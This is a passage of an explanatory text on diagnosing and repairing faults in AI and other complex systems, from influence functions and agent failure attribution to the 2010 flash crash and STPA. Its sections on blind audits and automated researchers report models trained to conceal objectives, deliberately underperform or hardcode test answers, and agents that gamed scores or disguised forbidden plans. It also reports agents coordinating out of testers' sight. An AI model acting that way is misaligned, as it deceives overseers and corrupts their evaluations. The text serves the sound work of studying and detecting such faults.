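Suppose that a customer-service agent built on a language model issues a wrong refund in 30% of runs of the same conversation. Delta debugging deletes an irrelevant message and runs the agent once. The failure has a 70% chance of not appearing, in which case the algorithm wrongly treats the message as necessary to reproduce it. To reduce that chance to 1%, the algorithm has to run each shortened conversation 13 times.

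The fault may also lie in the software around the model. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) examines 255 bug reports from four agent products and frameworks, focusing on faults that appear only when a particular response from the model makes the program running it misbehave. For example, a model might write a date in an unusual but reasonable format, and the program might then repeat the same request forever. Engineers who inspected only the model or only the program could easily miss such a fault. *When Agents Fail* (2026) collects bugs from seven agent frameworks and sorts them by type, root cause and effect. Both studies use reports that people chose to post, so they probably miss many faults that users didn't recognise.

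Even a company that controls both the model and the software can struggle to find the cause of a failure. In 2026, Anthropic needed more than a week to trace a fault in Claude Code. The fault occurred only in stale sessions, and an unrelated change to the display suppressed it in most of the sessions that engineers tried. The faulty change had already passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Users can easily mistake such a fault for a worse model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes several weeks of intermittently poor answers from Claude to three faults in the company's infrastructure.

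In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), Humbatova and colleagues published an early catalogue of 92 types of fault in systems that use neural networks. According to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), they analysed 1,059 online posts and issue reports, interviewed 20 developers and checked the result with 21 others. Some of the faults are poor choices rather than slips, such as an unsuitable loss function, the formula that training is meant to minimise. The 2024 study assigned several types of fault to some repairs because the programmers had changed several parts of the model at once. If the model works better after such a repair, the improvement doesn't show which part was at fault.

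Sculley and colleagues at Google explained in 2015 why learned systems are hard to change one part at a time. They called the problem entanglement, or "changing anything changes everything". Suppose that a taxi estimates distance from a weighted average of camera and radar readings. If both have independent errors of the same typical size, training should give each a weight of about 0.5. If a new camera halves the typical camera error, retraining will move the weights to about 0.8 for the camera and 0.2 for the radar, although nobody changed the radar. If fog later makes the camera less accurate than the radar, the taxi will rely too heavily on the camera.

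### A habit that came from a reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an unusually complete account of how a company traced a model's learned habit to its cause. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. The habit was mostly harmless, but it grew in later models until employees and users complained.

OpenAI's researchers first looked for the conditions in which ChatGPT mentioned goblins. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The researchers then compared answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same training tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned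 these creatures.

However, mentions of goblins also increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions. According to OpenAI, the reward taught the model a habit that spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded, and training on some of the model's own answers then strengthened the habit. This explanation fits the evidence well, but OpenAI doesn't report the most direct test, which would be repeating the training with only that reward removed.

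This investigation was easier than most because a word search could serve as the oracle. Tracing a tendency to flatter users, for example, would have been harder because graders would disagree about which answers showed it.

### Looking for causes in the data and inside the model

Training-data attribution asks which training examples contributed most to a particular output. Its inputs are the trained model, its training examples and the output in question. The obvious method is to remove each example in turn and retrain, but that is far too expensive for a large model. Influence functions, a tool from statistics that Koh and Liang applied to machine learning in 2017, estimate the effect without retraining:

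I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the loss, z is a training example and t is the test case. The gradient ∇L shows how the loss on each example would change if the model's parameters changed slightly. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how strongly the other training data hold the parameters in place. The result, I, is the rate at which the loss on t would change if z were given more weight in training. With n training examples, removing z changes the loss on t by about −I/n.

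For example, a model with one parameter might predict how many minutes a passenger takes to board. Training on four records (1, 2, 3 and 10 minutes) minimises half the squared error, so the best prediction is their average, 4. For a test passenger who took 2 minutes, the loss is 2 and the gradient is 4 − 2 = 2. The gradient for the record of 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and H is 1. The influence is therefore −2 × (−6) = 12, so the formula predicts that removing this record will lower the loss by 12/4 = 3. Removing it actually lowers the prediction to 2 and the loss by 2. The method correctly identifies the most harmful record but overestimates its effect.

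The errors can be worse in a large network. With a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss, which is often untrue. It also ranks only examples in the training set. If a taxi's detector fails because its training images included almost nobody carrying plywood, there may be no training example that caused the failure.

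Interpretability methods instead examine the model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing a prompt. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that rewrites these numbers as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers label the features by looking at the text that activates them, so the output might be a list such as "criticism of governments" and "exam question". The labels can be wrong or too vague. A feature may also be active without affecting the answer, so researchers need to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

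A third approach compares a model before and after training. Engineers give both versions the same inputs and look for differences in their answers or activations. For the taxi's detector, they might find images in which only the new version misses a cyclist. This can identify the update that introduced a fault, as it could have for the calculator hacking that began with GPT-5.1. But an update usually changes many things at once, and the comparison doesn't reveal faults that both versions share.

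### Blind tests of diagnosis

It is hard to measure how well these methods work on real failures, because nobody knows the true cause for certain. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that objective. Three of four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *AuditBench* also cites a less encouraging test from 2025, in which the models' answers alone were not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

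People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. One version gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and another subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it. They also used two kinds of further training to stop the models from disclosing the behaviour, which gave 56 models.

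The investigator could chat with a model and use one extra tool, then had ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The table shows how often one of them was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
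| Summaries of automated behavioural audits | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools didn't examine the model's internals. For example, when asked to write the user's side of a conversation, the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then claimed to work at different companies and discovered the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs on the easier versions.

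Interpretability tools helped in some cases. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator found one model's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, but in only 1 of 16 without one. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The tool reported features related to programming contests, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles. The attempt to encourage honesty made things worse, because models falsely admitted to misbehaviour and the investigator pursued those admissions.

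Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrowly planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that emerge during ordinary training. A stronger investigator might do better, but an unsuccessful search by today's tools isn't good evidence that a model has no hidden fault.

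### Which agent failed, and when

When several agents share a task, engineers usually have a complete log of what each one did, but finding the mistake in it can take a long time. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 systems of language-model agents into a dataset called Who&When. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and settled those by discussion.

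The dataset defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several, the earliest one counts. Zhang and colleagues asked language models to find this error by reading the whole log at once, checking one step at a time, or repeatedly judging which half of the remaining log contained it.

Reading the whole log was the best way to identify the agent responsible for a failure, with an accuracy of 53.5%. Checking each step was the best way to identify the step responsible, but its accuracy was only 14.2%. Averaging the random baselines in the same way gives about 21% for agents and 12% for steps, so the models were barely better than chance at finding the step. Performance fell towards zero on the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps. Counting answers within five steps of the right one as correct raised the step accuracy for hand-built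 systems to 43.1%, which might be enough to save an engineer some reading.

These experiments used GPT-4o, o1 and other models that are now well out of date, so the percentages probably understate what current models can do. But the task remains difficult. *DCFA* (2026) reports that existing methods still do worse on long logs, and proposes following a graph of which steps depended on which. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the step where a problem becomes visible may only be the result of an earlier error. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a method can identify the right agent but the wrong step, so a method that scores well at identifying agents may be of little help in repairing the failure.

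Researchers also disagree about which step counts as the cause of a failure. Suppose one agent writes the wrong date at step 3, and a second agent, whose job is to check dates, approves it at step 9 and sends the booking. Under the definition in Who&When, the decisive error is at step 3, because correcting the date would have saved the task. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead uses the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails, which is step 9, because the checker could still have caught the mistake until then. An engineer might reasonably repair either agent or both.

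Both definitions depend on what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. The experts who labelled Who&When judged this by reading logs, not by rerunning the systems with the mistake corrected. Rerunning them would give better evidence, but it would have to be done several times because the agents' answers vary between runs. Neither definition helps much if the failure came from an interaction in which no single step was wrong.

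### Repairs and their side effects

Even when engineers know the cause, they have to choose where to intervene. The options differ mainly in what else they might change.

| Repair | What changes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the data and train again from the start | potentially every parameter | the new model may differ from the old one in unrelated ways |
| Train the existing model further | many parameters | skills that the new examples don't exercise may get worse |
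| Edit the model directly | selected parameters | the edit may affect other inputs with similar activations |
| Add an outer rule, such as a filter or an instruction | software around the model | the fault remains, and the rule may conflict with others |

A small calculation shows why even a precise edit can have side effects. Suppose that one layer of a model multiplies its input, a list of numbers k, by a matrix W. Engineers want the output for k to be v instead of Wk. The simplest edit is

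W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

which gives exactly W′k = v. For any other input m, the output changes by (v − Wk) × (kᵀm)/(kᵀk). If k and m have the same length and a similarity of 0.3, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, then m receives 30% of the correction. The edit leaves m alone only if the two are at right angles. More elaborate methods try to protect other inputs, but engineers can check only the ones they think of.

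OpenAI combined several of these options to repair the goblin habit. It retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of training data. The researchers had to check which words to filter, because most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 had started training before they found the cause, so they also added an instruction to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to avoid the creatures. OpenAI published a command that removes this instruction for users who want the habit back, which shows how an instruction can suppress a habit without removing it from the model.

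### Repairs by automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could develop repairs by themselves. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to repair ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and invented facts, in small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

Five agents worked on each failure at the same time. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and saw its score on three to five benchmarks. They shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours. A repair's score on each benchmark was the percentage it closed of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores. A repair that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks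 and none on a third would have a geometric mean of zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%.

Several precautions made it harder for the agents to cheat. They couldn't see the benchmarks' test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and a separate program checked their code. The researchers also kept one benchmark hidden for each failure. In all ten cases, the best repair did better than the original model on the hidden benchmark. Selected repairs also worked on larger models and did better in almost all of the automated conversations that probed for the failure. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, their repairs didn't generalise, which suggests that a single failing test is a poor target for retraining.

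Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose repairs for seven of the ten failures, and collected 30 ideas. The best agent repair beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't see a score and try again, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also makes the chosen repair look better than it is. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents can supply many promising repairs for people to refine.

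The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these they resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and in others they built training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts, but they warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could be harder to catch.

The check for side effects was fairly narrow. It covered school-level mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, and the researchers rejected a repair only if the confidence interval for its score fell entirely below the original model's. The check could therefore miss a modest loss in these skills, or any loss in others. The researchers also didn't test whether the repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

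Repairing one failure can also make another worse. When the researchers used Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they had it work on all ten failures together. They rejected any method that significantly worsened one of them, made the model better at recognising tests, or made it more likely to refuse harmless requests. After about 60 hours, the best repair, which used only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% in automated audits, compared with 72% for the released model. This is impressive for so little data, but the result covers only the ten measured failures.

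Unlike an engineer tracing a fault, these agents looked for training that raised a score and didn't have to establish why the model had misbehaved. That may be enough when good benchmarks exist, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no score to raise for a new or rare failure.

### Checking a repair on the road

A repair can fail its final check even when engineers have a plausible explanation of the cause. In 2025, Waymo's taxis stopped for school buses in Georgia and Texas but then drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing, although the law required them to wait. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes Waymo's explanation that it had designed the cars not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. A car that had correctly stopped could therefore move off to get out of the bus's way, as would be sensible with an ordinary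 bus.

Waymo told the Austin school district on 5 November that it had updated its software to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses. By 20 November, the district had counted five more violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In December, the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes, and the company tested two cars with them for four hours. Two or three more violations followed, and the district's total reached 24 by mid-January.

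An afternoon of testing can easily miss a fault like this. A repaired car that still wrongly passes one stopped bus in 200 would have about a 61% chance of handling 100 staged encounters without a mistake. By the 3/b rule, engineers would need about 600 encounters without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 200, and they would have to be as varied as encounters on real streets.

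In 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into whether the repair had been adequate, as Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports. The regulator said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. To judge that record, the regulator would also need to know how many stopped school buses the cars had encountered since then.

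## Failures that arise from interaction and feedback

A system can fail because of how its components respond to one another, even when every component does what its designers specified. Debugging usually ends when someone finds a defective part, such as a wrong line of code or a badly chosen reward, but these failures have no such part. Financial markets provide an unusually well-documented example because exchanges record every order.

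### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, with no news that could explain the swing. Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The report focuses on the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

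Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, the standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and it sold the contracts in about 20 minutes. When the same company had made a similar sale earlier, partly by hand and with attention to price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

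| Time (p.m.) | What happened | E-mini price |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling | already falling |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 | falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, but buy only about 200 on balance | falls another 1.7%, to 1,056 |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses trading for five seconds | no trades |
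| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes | soon begins to rise |
| 2:51 | The program finishes | still rising |

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and rarely hold much for long. By passing the same contracts back and forth, they raised the volume without adding lasting buyers. The 27,000 contracts traded in those 14 seconds alone added nine per cent of that number, about 2,400, to the program's selling target for the next minute. The rule used volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, which is often reasonable but was badly wrong that afternoon.

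A second crisis followed in individual shares. Many trading firms had safeguards that paused their programs when prices moved too far. This is a sensible runtime monitor for one firm, but when many firms paused or withdrew together, most of the buyers were gone. Some sell orders then met only stub quotes, which are placeholder offers at prices so extreme that nobody expects to trade at them. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then returned to $39.51 by 2:50. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

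### The dispute over its cause

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, objected that the fund had made less than 5% of the sales during the steepest three and a half minutes, and more than half of its own sales after prices had turned. Both points are compatible with the official account. A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume makes up less than 9% of current volume when volume is rising fast. The regulators also put more weight on the balance between longer-term buyers and sellers than on the fund's share of volume. Between 2:32 and 2:45, longer-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than longer-term buyers bought, and the program had sold about 35,000. Without the program there might have been no gap, although other traders would also have behaved differently.

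*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every account that traded the contract. The high-frequency traders' buying and selling had the same statistical relationship to price changes during the crash as on the three previous days. A tester who had studied those firms on the earlier days would have predicted their behaviour correctly but still not have foreseen the crash. The combined net position of these traders and the slower market makers never exceeded 6,000 contracts, far too small to absorb a sale of 75,000.

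Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* examines the connections between markets and offers what it calls suggestive evidence that arbitrage had broken down. Arbitrage traders buy where a price is low and sell where it is high, which keeps prices in line and lets a seller in one market reach buyers in another. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen says the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash.

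In 2015, US authorities also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London whose software placed large orders to sell E-minis that he intended to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), these orders made up 20% to 29% of all standing sell orders before he cancelled them at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest fall. He admitted contributing to the imbalance in orders, but that doesn't establish what would have happened without his. Aldrich and colleagues had found little or no relationship between orders so far from the current price and later price movements, and considered it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders had caused the crash.

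Nobody can rerun the afternoon with one participant removed, as a delta debugging program would. Analysts also lack the specifications of the trading programs involved. The best-supported explanation is a large, fast sale into a market with few buyers, but it is a judgement about a single run.

### Looking for unsafe control actions

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a common method of hazard analysis, lists the ways each part could fail and traces the effects. It is poorly suited to an accident in which the parts worked. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for such cases. It has four steps:

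1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards, meaning the system states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, work out when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Find out how each of these could happen, including when no part has failed.

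The fourth step often depends on the controller's process model, which is its representation of whatever it controls. The process model in the fund's selling program equated high trading volume with plenty of buyers.

In the taxi fleet, one control loop connects a stopped taxi to the remote staff. The taxi sends video of a van blocking its lane, and a staff member can permit it to drive around the van. The hazard is a taxi moving into the path of a person or vehicle.

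| Way of going wrong | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Permission withheld | The taxi stays stopped on a tram crossing as a tram approaches |
| Permission given | A child is standing behind the van, out of the cameras' view |
| Permission given too late | The road was clear in the video, but a pedestrian has since stepped out |
| Permission lasts too long | The taxi has passed the van but continues on the wrong side of the road |

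In the late-permission example, suppose the video link may have a delay of up to two seconds, staff may take one second to respond, and the taxi must obey a valid command at once. All three can meet their specifications and the taxi can still set off based on a picture three seconds old. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 4.2 metres in that time, enough to get from the pavement well into the lane. The analysis therefore adds a requirement that the taxi reject any permission based on video more than, say, one second old and check its own sensors before moving. The taxi must measure the video's age from when the camera took the picture, because measuring from when the staff member pressed the button would miss most of the delay.

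The same diagram shows a fleet-wide problem. If a storm stops 60 taxis at once, and five staff members need 30 seconds for each, the last taxi waits five and a half minutes for attention. Meanwhile, the stopped taxis block others, which also send requests for help. Waymo had a similar problem in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights. The company said that a spike in its cars' requests for confirmation had created a backlog.

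The comparative evidence for STPA is favourable but limited. In a 2015 experiment by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 21 students applied STPA, FMEA and fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of failures) to three systems, including anti-lock brakes. With STPA, these beginners found a wider range of software safety requirements but took longer. Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the same collision-avoidance system for cars and concluded in 2019 that the results were similar. Leveson has also described a comparison on a nuclear plant design in which only the STPA team identified the scenario behind a real accident that the analysts had not been told about. This result is impressive, but it covers only one accident, and Leveson invented STPA.

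STPA doesn't give probabilities, so it can't show which of a hundred scenarios deserves attention first. It also depends on the diagram, and analysts who leave out how pedestrians learn from the taxis won't find the hazard this creates.

### Validating a simulated city

Engineers can explore such feedback with an agent-based simulation, in which taxis, passengers and pedestrians each follow their own rules and interact. Checking the rules one by one isn't enough. Petty cites a proof that models which are valid separately can't be assumed valid when combined, except in trivial cases. He also warns against relying on experts to judge whether the output is realistic, since they may have little experience of behaviour that emerges only from interaction.

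Modellers therefore compare aggregate patterns. As in real markets, extreme price movements in a simulated market should occur more often than a bell curve predicts, and turbulent days should come in clusters. For the taxis, the pattern might be the number of cars busy at rush hour. On average, this equals the number of trips starting per hour multiplied by the length of a trip in hours.

Suppose 400 of the 500 taxis are normally busy, with 1,000 trips an hour lasting 24 minutes each. At rush hour the number of busy taxis rises to 480. In one simulation, passengers request 1,200 trips an hour and each still takes 24 minutes. In another, demand stays at 1,000 trips an hour but congestion stretches each trip to 28.8 minutes. Both simulations reproduce the 480 busy taxis, but adding 50 taxis would help in the first and might worsen congestion in the second. Modellers can distinguish the two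 by also checking a second pattern, the average trip time. They get better evidence by matching several patterns at once, preferably including some they didn't use to tune the simulation. The best evidence comes from correctly predicting the effect of a change.

Aldrich and colleagues built a simulation in which a large sale and the prevailing market conditions produce a collapse similar to the crash, but they say that other explanations are possible. Their model shows that this mechanism could have caused the crash, but doesn't establish that it did.

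Sensitivity analysis changes the inputs slightly to see how much the results change. If 480 of 500 taxis are busy, making trips 2% longer raises that to about 490 and cuts the number free from 20 to about 10. An error of half a minute in the assumed trip time could therefore make a forecast of passenger waiting times badly wrong. Petty also suggests using sensitivity to check the model. If small changes produce large swings in the simulation but not in the real fleet, something in the simulation is wrong.

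Mittal and Risco-Martín warn in *Simulation-based Complex Adaptive Systems* that when several simulators run together, events can arrive out of order and produce collective behaviour that the real system doesn't have. For example, two simulated taxis might collide at a junction only because the computer simulating one taxi received the other taxi's position late.

### When predictions change the data

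A learned component can also be in a feedback loop with its own training data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave this problem a general form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results once people use the model. A model θ* is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that it causes:

θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ*)

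Here ℓ is the loss and z is a data point. If the company retrains a stable model on the latest data, it gets the same model back.

Three numbers determine whether repeated retraining is guaranteed to reach such a model. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution moves when θ changes by one unit. The loss must curve upwards in θ by at least γ everywhere, and its slope must change by at most β for each unit of change in θ or z. Perdomo and colleagues proved that each retraining then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If

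ε < γ/β

that factor is below one, and retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

Suppose the dispatcher uses a predicted delay of θ minutes on a bridge. When the prediction is higher, the dispatcher sends more taxis another way and the real delay is shorter. The real delay, z, averages 20 − εθ minutes. With a loss of (z − θ)²/2, the best prediction is the average of the latest delays, and γ and β both equal 1. The company retrains every week, starting from a prediction of 10 minutes.

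| Number of retrainings | Prediction if ε = 0.5 | Prediction if ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 15.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 13.8 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 13.1 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 6.8 |

With ε = 0.5, the predictions settle at 13.3 minutes. With ε = 1.2, the stable prediction is 9.1 minutes. The company starts closer to this value, but every retraining moves the prediction further away, and the thirteenth would make it negative. Since real delays can't be negative, the bridge would end up alternating between weeks with no delay and weeks with a 20-minute delay.

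A conventional test would miss this, because each new model fits last week's data perfectly, including any data held out for testing. The fault is in the retraining loop. If the company moved the prediction only halfway to the new average each time, the distance from 9.1 would shrink by a factor of ten each week.

The theorem's conditions are hard to meet, because the loss of a neural network doesn't usually curve upwards everywhere, and drivers may react to what the dispatcher did last month as well as to its current model. ε also has to be measured by experiment, since records made under one model don't show how the city would respond to another. Stability doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, since a model can predict a 13-minute delay correctly without making it shorter.

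### Groups of language-model agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) presents the most widely used catalogue of failures in groups of AI agents. The first version covered five frameworks and 150 tasks (*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents*, 2025). A later one covers 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks (*The Ineliminable Anchor*, 2026). Experts read some of the runs and defined 14 types of failure, and a language model then labelled the rest (*Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, 2026).

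In the later version, 44.2% of the labelled failures concern the system's design, such as agents that repeat finished steps or don't know when to stop. Another 32.3% are misalignment between agents, for example when one withholds information or ignores what another told it. The other 23.5% are failures to check the result properly. These shares describe mostly older models and the frameworks the researchers chose, so they are a poor guide to how often a new system will fail. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes the catalogue's conclusion that better models alone won't prevent all these failures, because even capable individuals can fail in a badly designed organisation. That is plausible, but testing it would require repeating the study with current models.

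Later work has looked more closely at messages. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes a scheme with four types of handoff error: missing data, references that drift, corrupted content, and requests to an agent that lacks the ability to carry them out. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies failures only in long discussions that ended with a wrong answer, so its data can't show how often the same lapses occur in discussions that reach the right answer. An engineer would need to know that before using the lapses as a warning sign.

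*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives three examples of agents estimating a probability. In one, mutual criticism pushed a minority with useful evidence into agreeing with the majority. In another, a chain of agents reached a confident answer because the later ones didn't check whether the earlier evidence had any substance. In the third, the agents settled near the middle of their individual views, a failure that didn't fit neatly into any of the 14 failure types.

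Conformity among agents can make their majority vote less accurate. If three agents are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If the second and third copy the first, the vote is right only 80% of the time, although each agent would score the same as before when tested alone.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by researchers at Google and MIT, compared 180 configurations to measure the effect of organisation. On a financial task that could be divided up, centrally coordinated agents did 80.9% better than a single agent. On tasks that required steps in sequence, every group tested did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Developers therefore have to test the arrangement they plan to use on the kind of work it will do.

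Testers who evaluate single agents also assume that the agents are separate. METR reported in August 2026 that agents had communicated and acted together even though their testers had treated them as isolated from one another.

### When the test disturbs the system

Some interactions appear only in the live system, where other participants respond to a test as they would to real activity. A trading firm that tests its software by placing large orders and cancelling them gives other traders the same false signal that Sarao did. In July 2017, several financial websites mistook Nasdaq's test data for real prices and showed Apple, Amazon and other companies trading at $123.47. No shares traded at that price, but a program that relied on those websites could have acted on it.

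Tests of safeguards can be dangerous, because testers may have to push the system towards its limits or switch off other protections. The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl happened during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps in a blackout. The operators had disabled several safety systems and were running the reactor in an unstable state.

Interaction can also make an experiment misleading. Suppose the taxi company gives half its cars a new rule for where to wait. Those cars make 11 trips a day each and the others make 9, so the rule appears to increase trips by 22%. But if every car made 10 trips a day before the experiment, the new rule has only moved passengers from one half of the fleet to the other, and people in the districts those cars left may be waiting longer. The company could avoid this bias by switching the whole fleet between the old and new rules on alternate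 days, but that would expose the whole city to any fault in the new rule, and cars left in the wrong places one day could still affect the next day's results.

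## Keeping a system validated after release

A taxi company's evidence at release covers one version of the software in one set of conditions, and both soon change. *A Roadmap Towards Resilient Internet of Things for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ratasich, Khalid and colleagues, 2018) groups the changes that can trigger faults over a long service life into environmental (such as ageing parts), functional (such as new requirements) and technological (such as replaced components). Software can also fail over time without being changed. The paper cites a fault in the Boeing 787 that could shut down its generators after 248 days of uninterrupted power, which a month of testing would not have triggered.

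### What an update does to earlier evidence

The 3/b rule treats every mile as a sample from a process with a constant failure rate. If engineers retrain the pedestrian detector after 30 million clean miles, the failure rate estimated from those miles may no longer apply. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They consider this wasteful because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. The old record is still relevant after such a change, but it is hard to say how relevant.

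Engineers who want to reuse the record need a reason to believe that the new situation is no worse than the old one. Salako and colleagues list several such reasons, each of which leaves some doubt. Engineers may have removed a known defect, but repairs sometimes introduce new ones. They may have added an independent safety monitor, so the new system should fail only where the old one would have, unless the monitor itself causes problems. Or the old conditions may have been harder, but the engineers could be wrong about what makes conditions hard.

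These arguments don't apply well to a retrained detector, because nobody can identify the defect that retraining removed and say that the rest of the detector is unchanged.

### How much "no worse than before" is worth

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a number, c, to represent the assessor's confidence that the new version's failure probability is no higher than the old one's. It then applies conservative Bayesian inference, which requires finding the least favourable prior.

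If the old version is known to fail once in 1,000 demands, the pessimist assumes that the new one is exactly as bad with probability c and otherwise fails every time. With c = 0.9, the expected failure probability is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10%. That is implausibly high, but a few tests can rule out a system that always fails. The next table is for an assessor who is 99% sure that the old version fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse.

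| Failure-free tests of the new version | Upper limit on its expected failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.0051 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 |

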